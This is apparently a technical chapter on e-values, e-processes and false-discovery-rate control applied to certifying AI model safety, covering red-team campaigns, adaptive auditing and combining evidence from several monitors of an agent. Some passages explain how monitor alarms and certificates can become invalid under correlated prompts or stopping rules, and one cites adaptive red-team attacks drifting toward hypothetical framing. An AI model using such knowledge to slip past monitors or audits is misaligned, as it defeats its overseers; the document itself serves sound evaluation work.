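To test at level α, the developer rejects the null if the e-value is at least 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Suppose the null is true and the e-value reaches 20 with probability q. Those cases contribute at least 20q to the expected value, and the other cases cannot reduce it because an e-value is never negative. The expected value is at most 1, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. This argument is Markov's inequality, and it assumes nothing else about the e-value's distribution.

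Take the unsafe null that the model's failure rate is at least 1%. The developer picks a rate that it expects a safe model to have, say 0.1%, and starts with an e-value of 1. Each answer then multiplies the e-value by the probability of that outcome at 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%:

- A pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

At a true failure rate of 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. At any higher rate it is below 1, because failures are more common. If the answers are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected multipliers, so the product is a valid e-value.

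With no failures, the e-value reaches 20 after 332 passes, and the developer can certify the 1% limit. The exact zero-failure test requires 299 passes. A failure cancels the gain from about 254 passes, so with one failure the developer needs 587 answers in total, compared with 473 for the exact test.

A bolder bet is to assume that a safe model never fails. Each pass then multiplies the e-value by 1/0.99, and a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. The e-value reaches 20 after 299 passes, the same number the zero-failure test requires.

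### Averages and products

Suppose five test suites test the same null hypothesis, that a system is unsafe, but share a judge and a harness, and their e-values are 60, 30, 8, 1 and 1. The average is 20, just enough to reject the null at the 5% level. The average is a valid e-value under any dependence because, if the null is true, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average.

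The product of the five suites' e-values is 14,400. This is a valid e-value if the suites are independent, but otherwise it may be meaningless. Suppose each e-value is 20 with a probability of 5% and zero the rest of the time, and all five are always equal. Each has an expected value of 1, but their product is 3.2 million 5% of the time, so its expected value is 160,000. A product of 3.2 million would look like overwhelming evidence, but it would be as likely as a single e-value of 20.

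Wang and Ramdas point out that two e-values can be multiplied even if they are not independent, as long as the second has an expected value of at most 1 under the null whatever the first one was. Fresh data can meet this condition even if the first result persuaded the tester to continue.

The drawback of averaging e-values is that evidence never accumulates. Five e-values of 10 have an average of 10, while their product would be 100,000. If four of the five are zero, the fifth has to be 100 before the average reaches 20, which amounts to a Bonferroni correction.

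A better general rule than averaging the e-values is unlikely. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 proof by Vovk and Wang about rules that treat all the e-values alike and remain valid under any dependence. The average, with or without the constant 1 mixed in, is the only such rule that no other valid rule can improve on in some cases without doing worse in others.

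Averaging e-values across the 20 safety metrics has the same drawback as merging their p-values, because each metric has its own null hypothesis. To certify all 20, the developer can use the smallest e-value, which is the e-value version of the intersection-union test. If any metric is unsafe, the smallest e-value cannot exceed that metric's e-value, so it is valid under any dependence.

### Converting p-values

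A calibrator is a function that turns any valid p-value into an e-value. One that Wang and Ramdas give is

e = p^(−1/2) − 1.

If p is uniform between 0 and 1, as it typically is at the boundary of the null, the expected value of e is the area under this curve, which is 2 − 1 = 1.

Converting a p-value to an e-value this way weakens the evidence. The p-value must fall to 1/441, or about 0.0023, before e reaches 20, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 3.5. To convert back, 1/e is always a valid p-value by Markov's inequality, so a developer that converts 0.0023 to an e-value and back ends up with 0.05.

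The reciprocal 1/p would give larger values, but its expected value under the null is infinite. Another calibrator sets e to 20 if p is at most 0.05 and to zero otherwise. It loses no power in a single test at the 5% level, but it gives a p-value of 0.06 an e-value of zero and a p-value of 0.0001 the same e-value as 0.05.

### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure controls the FDR with e-values. For 20 metrics and a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

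1. Sort the 20 e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least 20/(0.05 × k), or 400/k.
3. Certify the k metrics with the largest e-values.

The developer can certify k of the 20 metrics if each of those k has an e-value of at least 400/k. The threshold is therefore 400 to certify one metric alone and 20 to certify all 20. Suppose eight metrics have e-values between 52 and 90 and the other 12 are below 20. The developer certifies the eight because each is above 400/8 = 50, even though none is close to the 400 it would need alone.

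To prove the guarantee, suppose the procedure issues R certificates. Each false one adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. The procedure issues a certificate only if that metric's e-value, e, is at least 400/R, so 1/R is at most e/400. The false discovery proportion is therefore at most the sum of e/400 over the metrics on which the model is unsafe. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so with k unsafe metrics the FDR is at most k/400, and with all 20 unsafe it is at most 5%. The proof only adds up expected values, so the dependence between the metrics does not matter.

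By the same argument, the developer can choose which certificates to publish after seeing the results, provided every published metric has an e-value of at least 400 divided by the number published. If ten metrics have e-values of 45, the developer can publish all ten, since the cut-off is 40. It cannot publish only five of them, because the cut-off would then be 80.

E-BH gives the same result as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applied to the reciprocals of the e-values. Those reciprocals are p-values cautious enough to make the extra correction unnecessary. Ordinary p-values are less cautious. Suppose 1/p is rounded down to the nearest of the 20 cut-offs, or to zero if it is below them all. The result's expected value under the null can be as high as 3.6, which is the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction factor. Wang and Ramdas show that Benjamini-Yekutieli is itself e-BH with a particular calibrator.

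For the developer's 20 p-values, e-BH certifies six metrics with the Benjamini-Yekutieli calibrator and none with the general calibrator, e = p^(−1/2) − 1. The general calibrator converts the smallest p-value, 0.0002, to an e-value of 70.

E-BH does better when the developer builds the e-values directly from the test data. Suppose 19 of the 20 metrics have a 1% limit and no failures, while the twentieth has failed badly. The prompts within each metric are independent and the developer uses the bolder bet, but the metrics may depend on one another in any way.

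| Procedure | Guarantee | Dependence tolerated between metrics | Passes needed per metric to certify all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | FWER | Any | 597 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | FDR | Any | 431 |
| e-BH | FDR | Any | 304 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | FDR | Independence or PRDS | 304 |

In this case e-BH requires the same sample size as Benjamini-Hochberg but does not assume positive dependence. With the bolder bet, however, a single failure reduces a metric's e-value to zero, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of getting through 304 prompts without one.

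### Dependence inside an e-value

The e-BH guarantee holds even when the e-values depend on each other, provided each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. Correlated prompts can break this condition if the developer multiplies their results together to obtain an e-value.

Suppose the developer uses the bolder bet on 300 prompts, and the model passes or fails all of them together. After 300 passes, the calculated e-value is (1/0.99)^300, or 20.4. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes all 300 with 99% probability, so the calculation has an expected value of 20.2 under the null instead of 1. The developer would wrongly certify this model 99% of the time. Averaging the result with other e-values or using it in e-BH does not correct the error.

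The e-value for the red team's 1,000 failed attempts depends heavily on which assumption is made. In the following table, the null hypothesis is that at least 1% of attempts succeed, and each e-value is valid if the assumption in its row is true.

| Assumption about the attempts | E-value of the clean record |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 are independent | 23,000 |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.2, independent campaigns | 45 |
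| Any dependence within campaigns, independent campaigns | 1.65 |
| Any dependence among all attempts | 1.01 |

The second figure is the reciprocal of the probability of a clean record at the 1% limit. Under the beta-binomial model, that probability is 2.2%. If that model is right and the developer reports 23,000, the statistic it is using has an expected value of about 500 under the null.

For the third figure, the developer averages the multipliers within each campaign, which is valid under any dependence, and then multiplies the averages across the 50 campaigns. A clean campaign contributes a factor of 1/0.99 whether it had one attempt or 20, so the evidence is equivalent to 50 attempts, as it was when each campaign counted as one trial.

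The last figure comes from an e-value that doesn't require independence. Wang and Ramdas observe that if nonnegative measurements each have an expected value of at most μ under the null, their average divided by μ is an e-value however they depend on one another. Here, each failed attack scores 1 and each successful one scores 0. Under the null hypothesis that the system is unsafe, the expected score is at most 0.99, so even if every attack fails, the e-value is only 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

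The same construction is much more useful for showing that a model is unsafe. To test the safe null that at most 1% of answers are harmful, the developer divides the observed share of harmful answers by 0.01 to get the e-value. If 20% of the answers are harmful, the e-value is 20, and the developer can reject the safe null without assuming anything about dependence. Without such an assumption, a clean record still cannot prove that failures are rare.

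Small errors in the e-values' expected values raise the bound on the false discovery rate (FDR) only slightly. Wang and Ramdas show that if every e-value has an expected value of at most 1 + ε under its null, the FDR is at most α(1 + ε). With α = 5%, a developer that can show that leftover correlation raises the expected value to no more than 1.2 still has an FDR of at most 6%. The evidence for the 1.2 has to come from the design of the test or from data on how failures cluster.

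### Performance in simulations

Wang and Ramdas compared e-BH with the standard procedures on simulated test statistics. In most settings they generated 1,000 normal statistics, 800 from true nulls and 200 with means shifted by three standard deviations. The e-values were likelihood ratios of the shifted distribution to the null. The table shows the average number of rejections at a 5% limit. In its last column, 19,000 of 20,000 nulls were true.

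| Procedure | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Neighbours correlated at −0.5 | 20,000 tests, 1,000 real effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 149 | 145 | 149 | 520 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 79 | 77 | 79 | 178 |
| e-BH | 71 | 69 | 71 | 109 |
| e-BH with boosting | 85 | 81 | 86 | 160 |

Boosting works because e-BH compares e-values only with a fixed set of cut-offs, so an e-value between two cut-offs counts no more than the lower one. If the developer knows an e-value's distribution under its null, it can multiply that e-value by a factor that keeps the expected value under the null, after rounding down to the nearest cut-off, at no more than 1. For these likelihood ratios, a factor of about 1.4 is safe under arbitrary dependence, so the developer does not need to know how the e-values vary together.

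Plain e-BH was somewhat weaker than Benjamini-Yekutieli in all four settings. Boosted e-BH was slightly stronger than Benjamini-Yekutieli in the first three, but not in the fourth, where real effects were rare. Both methods made at most about half as many rejections as Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg stayed within its limit in all four settings, and even with negatively correlated neighbours, about 4% of its rejections were false. Less than 1% of rejections were false under the methods that tolerate any dependence, but these methods missed many correct rejections to guard against a failure that did not occur here.

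The gap almost disappeared in a second simulation, where the data arrived one observation at a time. A tester worked through 500 hypotheses in order, taking up to 50 observations on each and moving on as soon as the procedure could reject it. About a quarter of the nulls were false. E-BH made 73 correct rejections on average, against 75 for Benjamini-Hochberg and 70 for Benjamini-Yekutieli. With at most ten observations per hypothesis, the averages were 47, 49 and 38 respectively. Benjamini-Hochberg has no guarantee in this design, because earlier rejections change when the tester stops collecting data on later hypotheses.

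These p-values came from the running e-values, which suits e-BH. A red team that moves on once it has settled a question resembles the second design, while a fixed set of benchmark scores with known distributions is closer to the first.

### Getting more from the same e-values

E-BH is stricter than necessary, and Xu and colleagues improve it with a principle they call e-closure. For every possible group of metrics, the developer considers the hypothesis that the model is unsafe on exactly that group. The group's average e-value is a valid e-value for that hypothesis. A list of certificates is acceptable if, for every group, the share of the list that would be false under the hypothesis is at most 0.05 times the group's average e-value. This condition covers the group on which the model is actually unsafe, so the actual false share is at most 0.05 times a valid e-value, and the FDR is at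 most 5% under any dependence.

The closed e-BH procedure chooses the longest acceptable list, which always includes every metric that e-BH certifies and sometimes many more. In an extreme example from the paper, the 20 e-values are the odd numbers from 1 to 39. E-BH certifies nothing, because the k-th largest e-value is always below 400/k. Closed e-BH certifies all 20 metrics. If the model were unsafe on s of them, a share s/20 of the list would be false, and the list is acceptable if that share is never more than 0.05 times the average e-value of those s metrics. The average is lowest for the s smallest e-values, which are the first s odd numbers and average s, so even then the share exactly equals the limit.

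One of these certificates rests on an e-value of 1, which is no evidence. Controlling the FDR allows this because one false certificate among 20 is a false share of 5%. A developer can control the FWER instead. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the same averages then lead to a known procedure, e-Holm, which certifies a metric only if every group containing it has an average e-value of at least 20. In this example e-Holm certifies nothing, since the group with e-values of 39, 3 and 1 averages 14.3.

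Closure also improves procedures that start from p-values. Xu and colleagues apply it to Benjamini-Yekutieli, and Goeman (2026) applies it to Benjamini-Hochberg in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*. Both tested their versions on the same six datasets from the statistical literature. The table shows the number of rejections at a 5% limit.

| Number of hypotheses | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Closed version | Benjamini-Hochberg | Closed version |
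|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 50 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 | 801 |
| 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

The closed version of Benjamini-Yekutieli remains valid under arbitrary dependence, while Goeman's procedure requires PRDS or a somewhat weaker condition. The gains require no extra assumptions, but they are modest, and on the developer's 20 p-values closed Benjamini-Yekutieli certifies the same six metrics as before. There may be little left to gain from e-values alone. Xu and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Sun and Wang that closed e-BH is admissible, meaning that no procedure valid for all e-values can certify at least as much in every case and more in some.

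Larger gains require information about the dependence. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (Lee and Ren, 2024) traces much of e-BH's conservatism to one step of its proof. That step replaces 1/R with e/400, which is exact only if every unsafe metric has an e-value of either zero or exactly the cut-off. An e-value of 49 with a cut-off of 50 produces no false certificate, but it still uses up part of the expected value of 1 that the null allows. So does the excess of 250 when an e-value of 300 passes the same cut-off.

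Their method reduces this waste. For each null, the developer finds a summary of the data that, once fixed, makes the joint distribution of all the e-values known under that null. It then calculates how far it could lower the threshold for that metric before the expected value of the adjusted e-value exceeded that of the original. E-BH applied to the adjusted e-values rejects every null it rejected before, and it had more power in all of Lee and Ren's simulations. But the developer usually cannot supply the required distribution when its metrics share a judge whose errors it has not measured.

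*A General Framework for Multiple Testing via E-value Aggregation and Data-Dependent Weighting* (Li and Zhang, 2023) presents a way to combine e-values that controls the FDR both overall and within each group of hypotheses. This might suit a developer with separate metrics for cyberattacks, weapons and fraud. In the paper's simulations, simple fixed weights on the e-values often gave low power. Weights calculated from the data did better, but the proof that they control the FDR assumes independent p-values for the true nulls.

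Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, study procedures whose random choices make their results vary between runs. Averaging the e-values from many runs is valid but loses power, because it replaces values that were zero or exactly at the cut-off with values in between. They instead average the rankings of the hypotheses and then construct one set of e-values. This method found more real effects in simulations, but it controls the FDR only approximately in finite samples.

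### The objection about power

The main objection to e-values is that they lose power even when the test results are independent. In the 500-request test, four harmful answers gave a p-value of 0.028, which was enough to certify the 2% limit. For the same result, an e-value that bets on a true rate of 1% is 9.6, short of the 20 needed to certify. Betting on the observed rate of 0.8% would have given 10.7, the most any single rate could give. With the original bet, reaching 20 would require at most two harmful answers, whereas the p-value test allows four. A model with a true rate of 1% would therefore pass 12% of the time with the e-value, compared with 44% with the p-value.

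The loss comes from Markov's inequality, which has to hold for every distribution. A model at the 2% limit has a 0.26% chance of two or fewer harmful answers, so the e-value test uses only about a twentieth of the 5% error the developer was willing to accept. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) argues that validity and efficiency are separate questions. Markov's inequality shows that a cut-off of 20 is valid, but not that it is efficient. The paper recommends choosing the cut-off based on how the likelihood ratio behaves and how serious each kind of error would be.

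That advice works when the developer knows how the likelihood ratio behaves. This is the case for 500 independent requests, and the exact p-value is the better tool there. If the requests are correlated in an unknown way, neither the more efficient cut-off nor the e-value built by multiplication is justified, so the e-value's extra caution does not protect against clustered prompts.

A badly chosen bet can reduce power more than the cut-off does. With a bet on a failure rate of 0.1% against a limit of 1%, the e-value reaches 20 after about 445 answers on average if the true rate is 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model is still safe, but failures reduce the e-value faster than passes raise it, and the developer will probably never certify the model. The bet also made a large difference when Wang and Ramdas tested which of 496 cryptocurrencies had positive expected returns. E-BH selected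 three coins when the bet was to buy and hold, and 42 when the bet was to keep half of the money in the coin and rebalance monthly. Benjamini-Yekutieli selected 11 and 15 respectively.

A developer can hedge by dividing its stake among several bets, for example on failure rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. Polson and colleagues note that such mixtures stay valid. With three equal stakes, the final e-value is at least a third of what the best bet would have returned alone.

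Wang and Ramdas accept that p-values will often be more powerful when their assumptions hold. They argue for e-values when those assumptions are doubtful or when testing will continue. A developer with exact p-values from a single round of 20 metrics has little reason to convert them to e-values, because Holm's procedure and Benjamini-Yekutieli already remain valid under any dependence between the metrics.

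E-values become more useful if the developer plans to test again. The e-value of 9.6 was too small to certify the model, but the developer can multiply it by the e-value from a later test. If the developer draws 500 fresh, independent requests and again finds four harmful answers, the second e-value is also 9.6 and the product is 92, which is enough to certify the model. The developer can decide whether to run the second test after seeing the first result, and the chance of a false certificate stays below 5%. Rerunning the p-value test until one result is significant would not guarantee this limit.

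## Adaptive red teaming and monitoring over time

A red team rarely follows a fixed plan. Its members choose their next attacks based on which earlier ones came close, and stop when they find something or run out of time. Monitoring has no planned end. The exact test for the developer's 500 requests, however, assumes that the developer chose the requests and their number before starting.

Suppose the developer instead recalculates the p-value after every request and stops as soon as it is 5% or less. The null hypothesis is still that the harmful-answer rate is 2% or more. The developer can certify the model after 149 requests with no harmful answers, 236 with one, 313 with two, 386 with three or 456 with four. A model with a harmful-answer rate of exactly 2% has a 4.9% chance of passing at the first point and about a 12% chance of passing at any of the five. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems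 with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that if there is no cap on the number of requests, a tester who keeps checking the p-value is certain to reject a true null eventually.

Choosing each attack based on past results causes a different problem, because the p-value formula assumes that every request has the same failure rate. If the red team moves towards attacks that work, the failure rate changes from one attempt to the next, and the overall share of failures does not estimate the failure rate for any particular population of requests.

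### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever one chooses to stop. It is never negative, and its value E_t at time t depends only on the data so far. If the null hypothesis is true, then

expected value of E_τ ≤ 1

for every stopping rule τ. A stopping rule can use everything the tester has seen, but nothing from the future.

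Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how high an e-process can ever climb. If the null is true, then

P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

Suppose the tester stops when the e-process reaches 20, or at time n if it has not. The value at stopping is a valid e-value, so if the null is true, the probability that it is 20 or more is at most 5%. This holds for every n, so the tester can check the evidence after each result and reject the null the first time the e-process reaches 20.

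For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that the system is safe, meaning every attack has at most a 10% chance of success, and the red team bets that the true chance is 40%. A successful attack multiplies the e-value by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a failed one multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

| Attempt | Result | Multiplier | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Succeeds | 4 | 2.67 |
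| 3 | Fails | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 4 | Succeeds | 4 | 7.11 |
| 5 | Succeeds | 4 | 28.4 |

After five attempts, the red team can reject the safe null at the 5% level. If the next two attacks failed, the e-value would fall to 12.6, but the rejection would stand because Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the process ever reaches. The red team could also have changed its bet, for example to 60% after the second success, as long as it set each bet before seeing that attack's result.

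Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, note that any test that stays valid at every stopping time must rely on an e-process. Researchers already use e-processes when sampling from language models. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, certify that a chosen answer is the one a model gives most often, and the tester can stop sampling at any point. They stress that the certificate does not show that the answer is correct.

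### The condition on each step

The attacks in the table can depend on earlier results in any way. The red team can repeat an attack that worked, drop one that failed or switch to a new target. The requirement concerns the null hypothesis: at each attempt, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of success must be at most 10%. If that chance is p, the expected multiplier is

4p + 0.67(1 − p),

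which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 10%.

To certify a model, the developer needs the opposite condition, which is that the unsafe null implies every attempt, given the past, has at least a certain chance of success. A red-team campaign can easily break this condition. Suppose one campaign in 20 starts from an idea that works against the model, and each attempt in that campaign has a 20% chance of success. In the other 19, no attempt can succeed. The overall success rate is exactly 1%, so the model fails a safety threshold that requires a rate below 1%.

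The first attempt in a campaign has a 1% chance of success. But after ten failures, the campaign probably started from a bad idea, and the next attempt has only a 0.11% chance. After 19 failures, the chance is 0.015%. If a developer ignores this and multiplies its e-value by 1/0.99 after every failed attempt, the e-value will reach 20 after 299 failures. Even if the campaigns are independent of one another, this unsafe model has a 47% chance of going 299 attempts without a successful attack, so the 5% limit on false certification does not hold.

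The developer can avoid the problem by placing one bet per campaign. If the null hypothesis is that each campaign has at least a 5% chance of success, each clean campaign multiplies the e-value by 1/0.95. The developer's 50 clean campaigns give an e-value of 13, which is not enough. The developer can then decide to run more, and nine more clean campaigns would raise the e-value to 20.6.

The condition now applies to whole campaigns. If the model is unsafe, the next campaign must still have at least a 5% chance of success, given all the earlier ones. A red team that has used up its best ideas may not meet this condition. Rejecting the null hypothesis would then mean either that the model is safe enough or that the red team had become too weak to break it.

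### Two null hypotheses for one audit

Zhou and colleagues separate these two possibilities by testing two null hypotheses at once. They score each of the AI system's answers and set a minimum average score, q. A failure mode is a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and whose answers have an average score below q. The auditor is the person or program that chooses what to test.

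- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. This is a safe null, so rejecting it shows that the system has a failure mode.
- The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m observations, the auditor's strategy will reach a failure mode and from then on choose only failing subgroups. This is an unsafe null, and the system passes the audit if the test rejects it.

The null hypothesis for a model is that it meets the standard on every sizeable subgroup, so the auditor can choose the next subgroup in any way. But it must draw each input at random from that subgroup. If it kept repeating a request it knew the model failed, it could reject the null even though the model met the standard on every sizeable subgroup.

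The two nulls cannot both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. But they can both be false if the system has a failure mode that this auditor will not find. In that case, passing the audit is the correct test result even though the system is not safe.

The theorem linking the two nulls requires a strong enough auditor. Zhou and colleagues call an auditor's strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the subgroups it chooses eventually have average scores below q. They prove that with such a strategy, exactly one of the two nulls is true in the limit as the budget m grows. Passing the audit then certifies that no sizeable subgroup fails. Without a consistent strategy, passing certifies only that this auditor did not settle on a failing subgroup. Even with a consistent strategy, the theorem does not specify how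 large the budget must be in practice.

A second theorem limits how soon a system can pass. Before the budget runs out, an auditor that is about to find a failure produces the same data as one that never will. Therefore, no test that is valid at every stopping time can have more than an α probability of passing a system before observation m. Zhou and colleagues start testing the auditor's null only at observation m, but they test the model's null from the first observation.

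The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. The required accuracy was 85%. In the flawed systems, accuracy on chemistry questions ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest, while accuracy on biology and physics was at least 85%. The auditor could use 40 questions before the second test began and up to 250 in total. The adaptive auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after every answer to predict where the system would fail next.

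An auditor who knew the failing subgroup in advance could reject the null hypothesis for the model after as few as 15 to 25 questions. The most powerful adaptive method estimated the failure rate during the audit and spread its stakes over many possible starting points, which reduced the effect of losses while it was learning. Auditors with a strategy fixed in advance had little power to find the flaw and often passed the flawed systems. In 100 simulated audits of a system with no failure mode, no method falsely reported one, and the stronger auditors needed many more questions to pass the system.

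The second experiment audited a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. Over 40 repetitions with up to 400 observations each, the same adaptive method again had the highest power, except for an auditor with prior knowledge of the weak categories. The adaptive method also learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

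This experiment's data are 2,268 comparisons from only 81 notes. One badly handled note accounts for 1.2% of the comparisons, well below the 5% required to count as a failure mode. An auditor that learned to return to such a note could reject the model's null because of that note alone. The weak categories are real, so this does not undermine the result here, but an auditor of a better system would need to guard against it.

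Real red teams may not be consistent in the sense the theorem requires. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* describes a possible cause, which is that an attacking program that learns from its successes can narrow its search. Such a program could become very good at exploiting one weakness and never discover another. In the paper's 2026 experiment, attacks aimed at the same forbidden behaviour had lost 37% to 39% of their variety by round 12 in all three runs, while the success rate stayed above its starting level. The attacks shifted towards hypothetical framing. Some of the loss reflected changes in the length of the attacks, and the experiment could not establish the cause because it had no comparison group.

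Auditors can make a strategy consistent by reserving some tests for random exploration, though it may be slow. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining expert knowledge, which helps when data are scarce, with a data-driven search that eventually covers everything. The 50 failed campaigns support a claim about the whole model only if the developer can argue that its red team would have found any failure that matters.

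### Combining evidence from several monitors

A monitor's null hypothesis is usually that the system is safe, so its e-process grows as evidence of a problem accumulates. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) compare four rules for combining k such processes, one per data stream, into a single alarm. The global null is that the system works as intended on every stream. The last two columns of the table give the main terms in the upper bounds on each rule's average time to an alarm when k is large and α is small.

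| Rule | Raises an alarm when | One faulty stream | All streams faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | The largest e-value reaches k/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | The average reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | The product reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | The mean of the average and the product reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

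With the developer's five monitors and a 5% limit, if every monitor has an e-value of 3, the product is 243, which raises an alarm, and the average is 3, which does not. If one monitor has an e-value of 120 and the other four have 0.5, the average is 24.4, which raises an alarm, and the product is 7.5, which does not. Bonferroni also raises an alarm in the second case, because one e-value exceeds its threshold of 100. Bonferroni can never raise an alarm before the average does, because the average is always at least a fifth of the largest e-value.

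When all streams are faulty, the product's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. The full bound includes a term that does not shrink as the number of streams grows, so the factor of 1/k applies only to the part of the waiting time that depends on α.

The experiments broadly match the theory. Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams 1,000 times with α at 1%. When few streams were faulty, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, and the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps. With 30% faulty, all four rules took about the same time, roughly 140 to 200 steps. With 75% faulty, the product and the balanced rule were clearly faster than the other two, needing 50 steps or fewer.

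The researchers also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten kinds of image. Its predictions were biased by at least five percentage points on eight of them, and the product and balanced rules detected the bias fastest. After the researchers corrected the bias on every kind of image except colon endoscopy, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, and the balanced rule was nearly as fast.

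As with single e-values, the product is valid only if the streams are independent. Suppose the five monitors are copies of one another, and under the null each new observation multiplies every e-value by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Two increases in a row, which happen 25% of the time, take the product from 1 to 58 and raise a false alarm.

The balanced rule includes the product, so it has the same weakness. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for ten sets of unrelated medical images, but it is hard to defend for five monitors of the same agent, because one unusual but harmless task could lead all five to flag it.

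### Stopping decisions that use other streams

Averaging e-values is valid under any dependence, but averaging e-processes is not always valid. An e-process is guaranteed to have an expected value of at most 1 only for stopping rules that use the information it was designed for at each moment, called its filtration. A developer with several monitors will look at all of them before deciding to stop, and so uses more information than any single monitor provides.

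*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows the problem with two coins, one of which reveals the other's next toss. The same can happen with two monitors if one checks an agent's actions and the other reads its plans, which reveal each action one step early. Suppose that, under the null, each action is equally likely to multiply the action monitor's e-value by 1.5 or 0.5.

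The developer observes the first action, checks the plan monitor, and then observes the second action only if doing so will raise the e-value. The stopped value is equally likely to be 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5. Its average is 1.25, so it is not a valid e-value, although each monitor's process is valid on its own.

A test based on one monitor remains valid whatever information the developer uses to decide when to stop, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the process ever reaches 20. The Bonferroni rule for five monitors remains valid for the same reason. Averages and e-BH do not, because they rely on expected values. Wang and colleagues point out that e-BH may then exceed its FDR limit by as much as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can under arbitrary dependence.

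*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* gives an example with a single stream of data. Choe and Ramdas tested whether a sequence was random, using a process that is valid only if the decision to stop is based on certain summaries of the data. They instead stopped when the raw data showed five zeros in a row. Across 10,000 repetitions with truly random data, the value of the process at stopping averaged 1.39.

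The simplest remedy is to show that each new set of results depends on the past only through its known context, such as the prompts. Wang and colleagues prove that e-processes built stream by stream then remain valid for a developer who watches all the streams, even if results that arrive at the same moment depend on one another in any way. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that e-BH keeps its FDR limit at any stopping time under the same condition. The condition fails if a hidden factor carries over from one moment to the next, and it can fail if the streams are not synchronized, as when one monitor's logs arrive an hour late.

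If the developer cannot defend this condition, it can apply an adjuster, a function that reduces each e-process enough to make it valid whatever other information the developer uses. One adjuster takes the highest value m that the process has reached so far and replaces it with

√m − 1.

This adjuster loses a lot of evidence, since a process must reach 441 before its adjusted value is 20. Choe and Ramdas prefer an adjuster that loses less when the evidence is very strong, and they prove that some loss is, in a certain sense, unavoidable.

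Bonferroni is the better choice for the developer's five monitors. The average of the values adjusted by √m − 1 cannot reach 20 until at least one monitor's value has reached 441, and Bonferroni would already have raised an alarm when that value reached 100. With this adjuster, averaging can be faster only if there are more than 22 streams.

An adjuster also allows the developer to keep each monitor's best result. Suppose the developer applies e-BH at 5% to two monitors, which requires an e-value of at least 40 from one or at least 20 from each. The first monitor reaches 25 and then falls to 12, while the second rises from 10 to 25. The procedure never rejects, although it would have rejected both nulls had the developer stopped collecting data on the first monitor at its peak. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, construct a case where using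 the peaks without an adjuster raises the FDR to about 1.08 times its limit.

That excess is small, and in their more ordinary simulation of 200 correlated hypotheses the unadjusted peaks stayed within the limit. Adjusting the peaks restored the guarantee but appreciably reduced power. A developer that wants a strict guarantee has to accept the lower power, while one that uses e-BH for screening might reasonably leave the peaks unadjusted and risk a small excess.

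### False alarms over a long deployment

An ordinary e-process is poorly suited to a monitor that runs for months, because its value falls while the system behaves well. With the earlier bet of 40% against 10%, the e-value takes about ten observations to reach 20 if the fault is present from the start. If the fault appears after 100 normal observations, the e-value has typically fallen below a billionth by then, and it takes more than 80 further observations to reach 20.

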